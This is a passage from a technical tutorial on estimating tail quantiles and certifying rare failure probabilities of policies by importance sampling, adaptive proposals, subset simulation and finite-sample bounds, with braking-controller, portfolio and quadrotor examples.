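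A kernel estimate instead adds up the weights of the tests that score close to q̂, counting closer tests more, and divides by n and by the width of the window. The width must shrink as n grows, but slowly enough that n times the width tends to infinity. The error then shrinks like 1/√(n × width), more slowly than 1/√n. Nakayama (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of kernel density estimators when applying importance sampling*, proves that importance sampling can improve the density estimate at one point, such as q, but always makes it worse on average over the whole curve. In the five-task project at u = 0.001, nominal 90% kernel intervals contained the quantile 74% of the time with 100 tests and 89% with 6,400. For safety work, intervals that are too narrow are worse than intervals that are too wide.

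In batching, the evaluator splits the tests into b equal batches and estimates the quantile from each. The evaluator then reports the average of these estimates, plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation divided by √b. The unknown ψ/f(q) scales both the error of the average and this standard deviation, so it cancels from their ratio. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 90% interval with ten batches, it is 1.83, compared with 1.645 for the normal distribution. The method is valid as the batches grow with b fixed, under the same conditions as the normal limit.

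Small batches give biased quantile estimates, and averaging them doesn't remove the bias. In the ice example, the tests are split into ten batches of 100, and each batch's estimate is its sixth largest score, which is about 1.3 km/h too low on average. The estimate from all 1,000 tests is about 0.1 km/h too low. A variant called sectioning therefore centres the interval on the overall estimate and measures the spread of the batch estimates around it. This change is justified because the overall estimate and the average of the batch estimates have the same main term in the representation.

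Nakayama compared batching and sectioning on his 15-task project, using weighted tests at u = 0.001 and nominal 90% intervals. With 100 tests in ten batches, the batching interval contained the true quantile 71% of the time and the sectioning interval 97%. With 20 batches instead of ten, batching's coverage fell to 19%. Both methods had coverage close to 90% with 6,400 tests. Nakayama recommends ten batches. Pan and colleagues prefer a hybrid interval that has sectioning's centre and batching's narrower width. Sectioning is safer when failures are few. With 100 plain tests at u = 0.01, its interval contained the true quantile for Nakayama's project 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the hybrid.

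**The bootstrap.** The evaluator draws n tests with replacement from the n already run, keeping each score with its weight, and recomputes the quantile. Repeating this many times gives a set of estimates whose variance approximates that of q̂. Nothing needs tuning, but the approximation improves slowly. Liu and Yang prove that the relative error of the bootstrap variance is of order n^(−1/4). Their limit implies a relative standard deviation of about

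1.06 · √(w(q)/ψ) · n^(−1/4),

where w(q) is the weight of a test that scores q. In the ice example with 1,000 tests this is about 40%, or 20% for the standard error. Halving it takes 16 times as many tests.

Their theorem is proved for the normalised version and needs stronger conditions than the normal limit does. The weights must have a finite moment of some order α above 4, and the scores must have a finite moment under Q of some order β above 3, with α/3 > (β + 2)/(β − 3). If α = 6, for example, β must be above 8. These conditions ensure that q̂ has a finite variance, which the normal limit alone does not guarantee. The density and the weight must also vary smoothly near q. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 weighted draws at u = 0.01, the bootstrap variance was 0.0047 and the true variance was 0.0054.

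Pan and colleagues report much worse results. Their nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true quantile in 0.1% of experiments at u = 0.05 and 0.4% at u = 0.01. Their implementation may be partly responsible, because with 5,000 tests the average half-width of the intervals rounded to 0.000, which is implausible for continuous scores.

An evaluator can also build a 90% interval without estimating the density, by keeping every threshold t at which Ĝ(t) is within 1.645 standard errors of u. In the ice example with 1,000 tests, this interval runs from the 63rd to the 40th largest score, typically from about 26.7 to 33.2 km/h. This method needs no batches or choice of δ, and it avoids the straight-line error in the example with two groups of scores, but it still assumes that Ĝ(t) is approximately normal.

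### When few tests land in the tail

That assumption fails when few tests score above q. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) shows that, under plain sampling with known variance, the actual confidence level of a confidence limit for a failure probability can differ from the nominal level by up to about 0.47/√(expected number of failures). That is 9 percentage points with 30 expected failures and 47 points with one. For Ĝ(30) in the ice example with 1,000 tests, the same theorem gives a maximum difference of about 6 points.

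Observing 30 failures doesn't show that the approximation is good enough. Bai and Lam point out that inferring an expected count near 30 from an observed count of 30 already relies on a similar approximation, so the reasoning is circular.

A campaign that happens to miss failures has a low Ĝ, which lowers q̂, and usually a low ψ̂, so the interval may be too narrow just when the estimate is too low. Uneven weights make this worse. Yao and Tikhonov (2026) explain in *Post-stratified importance sampling* that the variance estimate depends on squared weights, so a few extreme weights dominate it even more than they dominate the average. In the five-task project, with 100 weighted tests at u = 0.00001, nominal 90% intervals contained the quantile only 84% of the time, even when Nakayama used the true density.

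Each way of handling the density also has a problem. Finite differences give a standard error of zero if both levels select the same score, and a kernel estimate may use only one or two scores. The bootstrap cannot produce a score larger than the largest observed, so it gives little information about the upper side when q̂ is the largest or second largest score.

Batching divides a small number of failures among the batches. With 100 plain tests at u = 0.01, the estimate from each of Nakayama's ten batches could only be the largest of its ten scores. The average was 21% too low, and nominal 90% intervals contained the true quantile 4% of the time. Intervals using the true density contained it 94% of the time, so batching caused most of the shortfall in coverage.

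For plain sampling, an evaluator can use the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures instead of the normal approximation. Bai and Lam confirm that the resulting interval for the probability always reaches its stated confidence level, though it is wider than necessary. The binomial interval does not apply when the weights are unequal, because Ĝ(t) then depends on the weights of the failures as well as their number.

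## Choosing the distribution to test from

When too few tests land in the tail, the remedy is a better proposal distribution, meaning one that gives a smaller standard error under the formula.

### The ideal proposal

The proposal Q affects the standard error of q̂ only through

ψ² = E_Q[w² · 1{h > q}] − u².

Since ψ² is a variance, it can't be negative, so the second moment is at least u². It equals u² when every test scores above q and has weight u. The ideal proposal is therefore P restricted to the cases above the quantile:

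Q*(θ) = P(θ) · 1{h(θ) > q} / u.

*Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) discusses the same proposal for a fixed threshold and calls it impractical because its formula contains the probability being estimated. In quantile estimation, the evaluator knows that probability, u, but not q, so the problem is still circular. Even an evaluator who knew q would need to know which cases score above it before running the policy on them.

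Q* would also give no finite estimate, because the running sum of n weights of size u reaches nu at the last test and never exceeds it. A usable proposal must include scores somewhat below q. Suppose the evaluator of the invented braking controller could draw only cases with impacts above 20 km/h, which have probability 0.002. Every weight would be 0.002, half the tests would have impacts above 30 km/h, and ψ² would be 0.001 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 0.000001. With 1,000 tests, the standard error would be about 0.5 km/h, compared with 2.0 when half the tests are on ice.

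Aiming at the wrong threshold can be expensive. Let the score have a standard normal distribution in deployment, and draw the tests from a normal distribution centred at c with the same spread. The second moment is then

E_Q[w² · 1{h > q}] = exp(c²) · P(Z > q + c),

where Z is standard normal. At u = 0.001, q is 3.09. With c = 3.09 the variance ψ² is 287 times smaller than under plain sampling. With c = 6 it is only about 5 times smaller, and with c = 7 it is almost 6 times larger.

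He et al. use an inequality to describe how not knowing the quantile q affects the variance. If the evaluator must fix the proposal first, the worst variance over all possible quantiles is at least as large as it would be if the proposal could depend on q. The inequality holds for any function of two variables, so it does not show that the difference is large, but the example with c = 7 shows that it can be.

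### When the evaluator controls only part of the randomness

So far θ has included everything random. Often the evaluator can choose only some of it, such as the starting conditions x, and the rest varies from run to run. Let f(x) be the probability that a run starting from x scores above the threshold. The second moment becomes

Σ P(x)² · f(x) / Q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ P(x)·√f(x))², with equality when

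Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x).

Suppose 1% of drives are icy and fail 9% of the time, while the others fail 0.01% of the time. Sampling in proportion to P·√f puts 23% of the tests on ice and cuts the variance sixfold compared with plain sampling. Sampling in proportion to P·f puts 90% of the tests on ice, but has exactly the same variance as plain sampling. The other drives then get so few tests that each test has a weight of about 10, and any failure among them moves the estimate a lot.

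Uesato and colleagues used the square-root rule in 2018, with a neural network's prediction in place of the unknown f. Their trained agents failed too rarely to train the network, so they used failures of related but less robust agents, including data left over from training. On the simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task, they found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than with random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. They estimated failure probabilities, but the same rule works for a quantile if f is the probability of a score above q. The method relies on the weaker agents failing in the same situations as the final one.

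### Tilting towards worse inputs

Exponential tilting needs no trained predictor. Let Y(θ) be a quantity with a known distribution that tends to be large when the hazard score is. The evaluator multiplies the probability of each case by an exponential factor:

Q_a(θ) = P(θ) · exp(aY(θ) − K(a)), where K(a) = log E_P[exp(aY)].

The term K(a) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the weight is exp(K(a) − aY). Suppose Y is the hazard score itself. Every test above a threshold t then has weight at most exp(K(a) − at), so the second moment is at most exp(2K(a) − 2at). This bound is smallest when K′(a) = t. Since K′(a) is the mean of Y under Q_a, minimizing the bound means tilting until the average score equals the threshold. For a standard normal score, this tilt moves the centre to t and leaves the spread unchanged, which is the choice c = q above.

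In the earlier example of an exponential score with mean 1 at u = 0.0001, the recipe gives a proposal with mean 9.2, while the best mean is 9.7. The variances differ by only about 0.2%, so there is little reason to search for the exact optimum.

Nobody knows the distribution of a policy's hazard score in advance, so Y has to be a cheap stand-in. Finance has a standard one, the delta-gamma approximation. Over a short period, a portfolio's loss is roughly a constant plus a quadratic function of the changes in market prices. The linear coefficients come from the portfolio's first derivatives ("delta") and the quadratic ones from its second derivatives ("gamma"). If the price changes are jointly normal, a change of coordinates turns the random part into

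Y = Σ (bᵢZᵢ + λᵢZᵢ²),

with independent standard normal Zᵢ. Tilting by Y keeps every Zᵢ normal, with variance 1/(1 − 2aλᵢ) and mean abᵢ/(1 − 2aλᵢ), provided 2aλᵢ is below 1. The evaluator solves K′(a) = t minus the constant, draws the Zᵢ, and computes the portfolio's full loss for each draw. Because the scores come from the full loss and the weights are exact, a poor approximation makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change what it converges to.

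An evaluator of braking software could similarly use a textbook stopping-distance formula to guide the choice of tests, while still scoring each test with the simulator.

Bardou, Frikha and Pagès (2009), in *Computing VaR and CVaR using Stochastic Approximation and Adaptive Unconstrained Importance Sampling*, reject the delta-gamma approximation for energy portfolios held for one to ten years and for losses that depend on the whole path of prices. They also cite work showing that tilts of this kind can produce a variance that grows as the event gets rarer, or is even infinite. Tilting also fails when Y has a heavy tail, such as a Pareto tail, because E_P[exp(aY)] is infinite for every positive a.

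### Fitting the proposal to the failures found so far

The cross-entropy method needs no stand-in for the score, only a family of proposals with adjustable parameters. It looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal Q*, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q* of log(Q*/Q). Minimising this is the same as maximising E_P[1{h > q} · log Q(θ)], which is a maximum-likelihood fit to the tail cases. Because those cases are rare at first, the method approaches them in rounds:

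1. Draw a batch from the current proposal, run the policy, and compute the weights.
2. Find the score that a fixed share of the batch exceeds, often 20%. Use it as the threshold unless it is above the current estimate of q, in which case use that estimate.
3. Refit the parameters to the tests above the threshold, counting each by its weight.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the estimate of q, then draw the final tests.

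For many families, the refit is a weighted average. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to train policies that avoid bad outcomes, and one of its environments is simple enough to work through by hand. An agent crosses a maze by a long path or by a short one through a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and charges an exponentially distributed payment with mean 32.

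For a fixed policy that always uses the short path, with the payment as the hazard score, the quantile q at a tail level of 5% solves 0.2 · exp(−q/32) = 0.05, so q is 44.4. In the first round, the cases above the threshold are those with a guard, so the refit raises the guard's probability to 1. In the second round, 20% of payments exceed 51.5. This is above q, so the threshold is set to q, and the refit raises the mean payment to 76.4. These refits use exact averages, and results from real batches would scatter around them. After both refits, about 56% of tests exceed q instead of 5%, and the variance of the estimated probability falls about elevenfold.

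In their driving game, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader drives straight (probability 0.35), accelerates (0.3), decelerates (0.248), changes lane (0.1) or brakes hard (0.002), so only about 4% of episodes contain any hard braking. The cross-entropy method adjusts these five probabilities. It oversampled lane changes and hard braking until the average sampled episode was about as bad as the worst 1% of ordinary ones. The full training method, which also changes how the policy learns from the episodes, reduced the mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines.

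Greenberg and colleagues also need a quantile of the return, the total reward in an episode, but they estimate it without weights. They use only the 80 episodes in each batch of 400 that they draw from the original distribution. At the 1% level, there is a 45% chance that none of those 80 episodes falls in the tail. They use weights only to update the proposal and the policy, and they clip each of those weights to between 1/5 and 5.

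Capping large weights makes a tail estimate too low, and raising small ones makes it too high. Suppose the proposal raises the probability of hard braking from 0.002 to 0.02 and reduces the other probabilities proportionally. An episode with one hard braking then has weight 0.14, and an episode with two has weight 0.014. Clipping raises both weights to 0.2, which is about 14 times the second weight. If these episodes are the failures, the estimate overstates the danger, and running more tests does not correct it.

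In the maze, once the agent learned to take the long path, the guard no longer affected its return, and the proposal drifted back towards the original distribution. A proposal that suits one version of a policy may therefore be useless for the next, so evaluators should refit it after each update.

### Stretching ordinary cases

All these methods require the evaluator to pick a family of proposals. Deo and Murthy's method avoids this by stretching ordinary draws outwards. It relies on the fact that, in many models, cases that exceed a moderate level l and cases that exceed an extreme level t cluster in the same directions and differ mainly in scale. Deo and Murthy illustrate this with levels that are exceeded with probabilities of about 10⁻³ and 10^(−5.5).

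The method draws X = (X₁, …, X_d) from P and multiplies each component by a power of t/l:

Zᵢ = Xᵢ · (t/l)^(κᵢ), where κᵢ = log(1 + |Xᵢ|) / (ρ · maxⱼ log(1 + |Xⱼ|)).

The number ρ describes how fast the score grows when all inputs grow together, with ρ = 1 for roughly linear growth and 2 for quadratic. The largest component gets the full stretch and the smaller ones get less. With t/l = 2 and ρ = 1, for example, the draw (3, 1) becomes (6, 1.41). The evaluator runs the policy at Z and gives the test weight

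w = J(X) · p(Z) / p(X),

where p is the density of P and J(X) is the factor by which the stretch expands volume near X. The formula for J is explicit, so the method needs only evaluations of the score and of p. For a single exponential input with mean 1, stretching gives an exponential proposal with mean t/l, so l = 1 gives the same proposal as tilting.

Deo and Murthy prove that, as the exceedance probability p falls, the number of tests needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p. Under plain sampling, it grows in proportion to 1/p. Their theorem covers light and heavy tails, and scores computed by neural networks or optimisation programs. The crucial assumption is that extreme scores come from extreme inputs, with the score growing roughly like a fixed power of the input's size. This is plausible for delays and financial losses, but much less so for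 a pedestrian detector that fails at one particular sun angle, because stretching the inputs would not single out that angle.

The method is designed for estimating a probability at a fixed threshold t. To estimate the quantile q, the evaluator can set t to a rough estimate of q from a pilot run and then sort the weighted tests as usual, or keep updating t as the estimate improves.

### Keeping a share of ordinary tests

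Any of these proposals may be badly aimed, and a defensive mixture limits the damage. The evaluator draws a share α of the tests from the failure-seeking distribution S and the rest from P:

Q = αS + (1 − α)P.

Since αS is never negative, Q(θ) ≥ (1 − α)P(θ) for every θ. Dividing P(θ) by both sides gives

w(θ) = P(θ)/Q(θ) ≤ 1/(1 − α) = W.

With α = 0.8, no weight can exceed 5, whatever S is. The ice example is a defensive mixture in which every drive drawn from S is icy. Half of all tests are icy, so α is about 0.495. W is 1.98, which is the weight of every test that isn't on ice.

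The cap on the weights holds only if each weight uses the density of the whole mixture, whichever part produced the test. Greenberg and colleagues already sample from a suitable mixture, with 80% of episodes from the tilted distribution and 20% from the original, but they compute the weights of the tilted episodes against the tilted distribution alone. Mixture weights would never exceed 5, so they would need no clipping from above. In the maze example, the evaluator could also use them to estimate the quantile from all 400 episodes instead of 80, with a variance at least 40 times smaller.

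Mixing costs little when S is good. Because Q is at least αS, the second moment is at most 1/α times what S alone would give. For the normal score with c = 3.09 and α = 0.8, the reduction in variance falls from 287-fold to no less than about 217-fold. When S is bad, the cap protects the estimate:

E_Q[w² · 1{h > q}] = E_P[w · 1{h > q}] ≤ W·u.

The variance is therefore never much more than W times that of plain sampling. With c = 7 and α = 0.5, a sixfold increase in variance falls to at most a twofold one.

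Ordinary tests seldom land in a failure region that S misses, but when one does, it strongly affects the estimate. With α = 0.5, such a test has a weight close to 2. In a campaign of 1,000 tests at u = 0.001, nu is 1, so that one test makes q̂ at least as high as its score.

Choosing α means trading precision if S is good against protection if it isn't. Setting α to one half is a cautious starting point, since it at most doubles the second moment in either comparison. Knowing W also makes certificates possible at a finite number of tests. For language models, S can be an altered version of the model under test.

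### Updating the estimate and the proposal together

A simple way out of the circularity is to run a pilot campaign, estimate q roughly, fit Q, and discard the pilot. The final tests are then independent draws from one fixed proposal, and the earlier convergence proof applies unchanged. He and colleagues instead keep every test and update continuously. They start from any recipe that gives a good proposal for a known threshold, such as tilting:

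1. Draw a test from the current proposal and record its score and its weight under that proposal.
2. Recompute q̂ from all the tests so far.
3. Use the recipe to get the proposal for the threshold q̂, keeping its parameters within limits that widen slowly.
4. Repeat.

These tests are not independent. If an early test finds a crash on ice, later proposals favour ice, so later results depend on the first. The ordinary law of large numbers no longer applies, but a weaker property is enough. Fix a threshold t and let

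Dᵢ = wᵢ · 1{hᵢ > t} − G(t).

The proposal for test i is fixed once the first i − 1 results are in. The weighting identity holds for this proposal, as for any that covers the tail, so the expectation of Dᵢ given the past is zero. The running sum of these terms is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its present value. Each test's weight must use the proposal from which the evaluator drew that test. Reweighting early tests as if they came from the latest proposal breaks the martingale property and biases the estimate.

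The martingale differences Dᵢ are uncorrelated, since for i < j, E[DᵢDⱼ] = E[Dᵢ · E(Dⱼ | past)] = 0. The sum of Dᵢ/i therefore has variance Σ E[Dᵢ²]/i². If this variance is finite, the sum converges with probability one by the martingale convergence theorem. Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sequences, then implies that (D₁ + … + Dₙ)/n tends to zero, so Ĝ(t) converges to G(t). Applying this at q − γ and q + γ gives q̂ → q by the same two-threshold argument as before.

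He and colleagues assume that the second moment of the weighted tail terms grows no faster than i^(1−ε) for some ε > 0. The series is then finite, because its terms are of order i^(−1−ε). The limits in step 3 widen slowly to guarantee this. With a defensive mixture, E[Dᵢ²] is at most W·G(t), so the condition always holds. The estimate therefore converges however the evaluator changes S, as long as a fixed share of the draws comes from P.

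The proof in *Quantile estimation with adaptive importance sampling* is harder and uses a law of the iterated logarithm for martingales. This law requires the weighted terms to have a finite fourth moment and the proposal to converge, though not necessarily to the best proposal. It gives the exact size of the fluctuations, which the correction for non-unique quantiles requires.

The main theorem of He and colleagues also gives the limiting distribution of the error. If the score has a positive density at q, the recipe is continuous, and the weights are well behaved near the final proposal, then √n·(q̂ − q) has the same normal limit as if the evaluator had used the proposal for the true q from the start. Not knowing q therefore doesn't increase the asymptotic variance, but the theorem doesn't establish how many samples are needed before the limit is a good approximation.

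Their experiments with a standard normal score suggest that it takes thousands of tests. They centred the proposal at q̂ and repeated each run 200 times. The table compares their results at 128,000 tests with the reduction the second-moment formula gives for c = q.

| Tail level u | Reduction in variance, formula | Reduction in variance, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 times | 34 times |
| 0.001 | 287 times | 271 times |
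| 0.0001 | about 2,400 times | 1,913 times |

The gap in the last row comes partly from noise and partly from the limits on the proposal. He et al. capped the proposal's centre at √log(5n^0.9), which is 3.49 at 128,000 tests, below the quantile of 3.72. At u = 0.001, the cap no longer restricts the centre after about 6,800 tests, which helps explain why the measured reduction rises with the number of tests and then levels off. An evaluator who has a rough upper bound on q should use that as the limit instead.

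They also used the delta-gamma proposal to estimate the loss over ten trading days on a portfolio of options on ten assets. The variance fell by a factor of 345 at u = 0.001 and 3,147 at u = 0.0001.

A cheaper variant, stochastic approximation, doesn't store or sort the scores. After each test it moves the estimate by a small step:

q̂ₙ = q̂ₙ₋₁ + γₙ · (wₙ · 1{hₙ > q̂ₙ₋₁} − u),

with γₙ shrinking roughly like 1/n. Sorting is the safer choice when each test is expensive. It generally gave the lowest variance in these experiments, even though He and colleagues set the step sizes for the normal score using the true density at q, which an evaluator wouldn't know.

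Adaptive schemes can also stall at the start. If the first proposal is P and u is 0.001, nearly every early test scores below q and gives no information about how to adjust the proposal. Bardou and colleagues therefore start with an easy tail level, such as 0.5, and lower it gradually to u. They prove that this leaves the final normal limit unchanged. Egloff and Leippold tune the proposal to a blend of a moderate threshold and an extreme one, and the moderate threshold's share shrinks like 1/log(n + 1).

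They tried this on a portfolio of 2,000 borrowers, shifting only the two main directions of economic risk. The variance of the estimated share of losses below a given level was about 20 times lower than under plain sampling near the 99.9% quantile, and over 112 times lower near the 99.99% quantile. Lowering the moderate threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the estimated quantile only slightly, from 0.2271 to 0.2276.

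### Raising the threshold in stages without weights

Subset simulation, a form of a method known as splitting, also approaches the tail gradually but uses no weights. It relies on the fact that a small probability is a product of larger ones. For u = 0.001, the evaluator can keep a tenth of the cases three times:

1. Draw 1,000 cases from P, run the policy, and find the score t₁ that 100 of them exceed.
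2. Starting from those 100 cases, make small random changes to generate 900 more that also score above t₁.
3. Find the score t₂ that 100 of these 1,000 cases exceed, and generate 900 more above t₂ in the same way.
4. Find the score t₃ that 100 of the latest 1,000 exceed. This is the estimate of q, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The random changes must preserve the relative frequencies of P above the current threshold, and the Metropolis rule ensures this. When each change is as likely as its reverse, the evaluator accepts the new case θ′ with probability min(1, P(θ′)/P(θ)) if it scores above the threshold, and otherwise counts the old case again. The rule uses only the ratio of probabilities, so the evaluator needs to know P only up to a constant factor. By the last stage, the cases come from P restricted to scores above t₂, the kind of near-ideal proposal that the evaluator couldn't construct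 directly.

The three stages take 2,800 runs. If the cases within each stage were independent, the relative error of the probability would be about √(3 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 16%, compared with 60% for plain sampling with the same number of runs. At u = 0.000001, six stages would take 5,500 runs and give an error of 23%, while plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same error. The real errors are larger because neighbouring cases in a chain resemble each other.

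The score must also rank the cases that don't fail. The invented braking controller scores zero in 99.2% of drives, so t₁ would be zero and the first stage could not distinguish a near miss from an empty road. Giving each safe stop a negative score, such as minus the remaining gap in metres, fixes this without changing a quantile at 30 km/h.

Subset simulation can miss a failure region that none of the first 1,000 cases came near, because its chains move by small changes and rarely cross the safe cases that separate one failure region from another. Importance sampling with a defensive mixture is preferable when the evaluator can compute the densities and has some idea of where failures occur, because its tests are independent and its weights have a known upper bound. Subset simulation is more useful when no good family of proposals is available but the score rises steadily as cases get closer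 to failure.

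## Guarantees at a finite number of tests

Consistency guarantees nothing at a particular number of tests, and the normal intervals are only approximate. A regulator deciding whether to approve a policy needs a statement about the tests already run. A certificate is an upper limit U, computed from n tests, that satisfies

P(G(t) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ

at that n and for every possible policy. The probability refers to the random draw of the tests, and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate, 0.05 in the examples below unless stated otherwise. A certificate for the quantile is an upper limit on q with the same property. The demanding part is "every possible policy", because this includes policies that fail only where the proposal almost never draws a test.

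### What plain testing can certify

Under plain sampling, each test scores q or more with probability at least u. The m-th largest of n scores falls below q only if at most m − 1 tests score q or more. This happens with probability at most B(m − 1; n, u), the binomial probability of at most m − 1 successes in n trials with success probability u. The evaluator finds the largest m for which B(m − 1; n, u) is at most δ and reports the m-th largest score as an upper limit on q. Vincent and colleagues apply this limit to robot policies and trace it to 1945.

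With 10,000 tests and u = 0.001, m is 5, whereas the ordinary estimate is the 11th largest score. For the invented braking controller, the fifth largest score is typically about 41 km/h, while the true quantile is 30 km/h.

The method gives no limit at all if even m = 1 is too many. It therefore needs (1 − u)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − u).

This is 2,995 tests for u = 0.001, about 30,000 for u = 0.0001 and about 3 million for u = 0.000001.

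If a safety requirement fixes the threshold, the evaluator can count failures instead. After k failures in n tests, the upper limit on the failure probability is the largest p for which B(k; n, p) is at least δ. This limit is about 3.0/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. Certifying a rate of 0.0001 takes 30,000 tests with no failures, 47,000 with one or 63,000 with two. Vincent and colleagues note that no method without added randomness can improve on this limit.

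A policy that meets the requirement can still fail to get its certificate. If its true failure rate is 0.00005, half of what the requirement allows, 30,000 tests will contain no failures only 22% of the time, compared with 74% if the rate is 0.00001.

These limits apply to the simulator. Suppose the real probability of exceeding any given threshold can be up to 0.0005 higher than the simulated one. Then, by a formula that Vincent and colleagues derive, the largest of 2,995 simulated scores bounds the real quantile at u = 0.001 with only 78% confidence. To restore 95% confidence, the evaluator certifies the simulated quantile at level 0.0005 instead, which takes twice as many tests.

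### Limits for weighted tests

With weights, the evaluator averages terms X = w·1{h > t}, which lie between 0 and W and have mean G(t). The binomial distribution no longer applies, so the limit has to come from an inequality for averages of bounded terms.

The Hoeffding step of the convergence proof gives one directly. Setting exp(−2nd²/W²) equal to δ and solving for d gives

G(t) ≤ Ĝ(t) + W · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

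With W = 2, it takes about 600 million tests to bring the added amount down to 0.0001.

Bernstein's inequality, already used in the convergence proof, gives a sharper limit when the variance σ² of one term is small. Let S be the amount by which the sum of the n terms falls short of nG(t). Markov's inequality for exp(λS) again leads to a product of n factors. Expanding the exponential as a series shows that each factor is at most

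exp(λ²σ² / (2(1 − λW/3))), for 0 < λ < 3/W,

because the average k-th power of a term's distance from its mean is at most σ²W^(k−2). Write ℓ = ln(1/δ) and a = √(2ℓ/(nσ²)). Choosing λ = a/(1 + aW/3) then gives

G(t) ≤ Ĝ(t) + σ·√(2ℓ/n) + Wℓ/(3n).

A good proposal makes σ small. It does nothing to the last term, the range term, which depends only on the largest possible weight.

The evaluator doesn't know σ. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample standard deviation σ̂. They show that replacing one of the n results can change the sample variance only slightly, and deduce that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

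σ ≤ σ̂ + W·√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

Their result is for terms between 0 and 1, and dividing the weighted terms by W puts them in that range. The evaluator allows an error probability of δ/2 for this inequality and δ/2 for Bernstein's. Combining them gives the empirical-Bernstein limit:

G(t) ≤ Ĝ(t) + σ̂·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The factor 7/3 is the 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality plus 2 for not knowing σ.

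In the ice example with 1,000 tests, W is 1.98 and Ĝ(30) is about 0.001. The variance term adds 0.0004, but the range term adds 0.017, so the certified limit is about 18 times the estimate.

An upper limit on G(t) only has to guard against an average that is too low, so the convergence proof's bound for non-negative terms applies. It uses the second moment E_Q[w²·1{h > t}], which is at most W·G(t). Writing b = W·ln(1/δ)/n and solving the resulting quadratic for G(t) gives

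G(t) ≤ Ĝ(t) + b + √(b² + 2b·Ĝ(t)).

*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* builds a more general certificate on the same inequality. This limit, about 0.014 in the ice example, needs no variance estimate and is better than empirical Bernstein when failures are few. It doesn't benefit from a small variance, so empirical Bernstein is better with many tests and a good proposal.

All these limits require a known W, and the largest weight in the sample cannot replace it. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026), a study with applications to power grids, derives a finite-sample limit for an importance-sampling estimate. The limit is vacuous in the hardest settings without a tight bound on the weights, so for those settings the study reports ordinary estimates with their standard errors and effective sample sizes.

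### From a probability to the quantile

To certify q, the evaluator fixes a grid of M thresholds before testing, such as every 5 km/h, and computes a limit U(t) at each one with δ/M in place of δ. The chance that any of the M limits is wrong is then at most δ. The certified quantile is the smallest grid threshold with U(t) ≤ u, since G(t) ≤ U(t) ≤ u implies q ≤ t. This method requires no density and works for graded scores. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an empirical-Bernstein bound of this kind for weighted exceedances at M chosen thresholds.

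Using M thresholds raises ln(2/δ) to ln(2M/δ), which is 6.9 instead of 3.7 for a grid of 26. An evaluator who wants only the quantile can avoid this increase by starting at the highest threshold and working downwards, using the full δ at each one and stopping when a limit exceeds u. The certified quantile is the last threshold that passed. Let t* be the highest grid threshold with G(t*) > u. The reported value can be below q only if t* passed, which requires the limit at t* to be wrong, and this has probability at most δ.

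*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues) extends confidence limits at chosen points to a band around the entire distribution function. Because the function never decreases, a lower limit at one threshold also holds at every higher threshold. A quantile limit is then the point where the edge of the band crosses the required level.

Other bounds hold at every threshold without a grid. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted distribution function (capped at 1) is everywhere within

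√(8W²·ln(4/δ)/n)

of the truth. The error allowance is the same in the middle of the distribution as in the tail, so it has to be below u before it is any use. With W = 2 and u = 0.001, that takes 140 million tests. A version that uses E_Q[w²] takes about 70 million in the ice example. Even under plain sampling, the standard uniform bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, needs 1.5 million tests at this tail level, while the order-statistic limit needs 2,995. Uniform bounds suit an evaluator who wants many summaries of the same distribution at once. For a single tail quantile they are the wrong tool.

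### Do weighted certificates converge faster?

Dietrich and colleagues combine the empirical-Bernstein limit with a defensive mixture. To find where the controller fails, they first fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between tested conditions and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They enclose the failure region in a polytope, a flat-sided shape, and draw the share α of tests that target failures from inside it. They argue that if the proposal matches the failure region, the sample variance approaches zero and the gap between the limit and the true failure probability shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain testing.

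On their braking problem, where the true failure probability is 0.00845, the weighted limit's excess over the true value did shrink roughly like 1/n. The binomial limit's excess shrank roughly like 1/√n and fluctuated more. The choice of α made almost no difference.

Their other system was a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to be above 0.92 metres within a second and stay there, without exceeding 1.5 metres, until the end of a five-second run. With a million tests, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.000001, the weighted limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit was 0.0143, compared with a true rate of about 0.0137. Even an ideal failure-seeking distribution with this α would give a limit of about 0.0139 on average, so their result is about as tight as the theorem allows.

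The weighted limit converges like 1/n at the sample sizes tested because the range term dominates there, but this rate cannot last because a defensive mixture always has some variance. Even if S is exactly P restricted to the failures, some tests still come from P and find no failures, so the standard deviation of a term is about G·√((1 − α)/α). For the braking problem with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the variance term overtakes the range term after a little over half a million tests. From then on, the weighted limit converges like 1/√n, as plain testing does, but with a much smaller constant.

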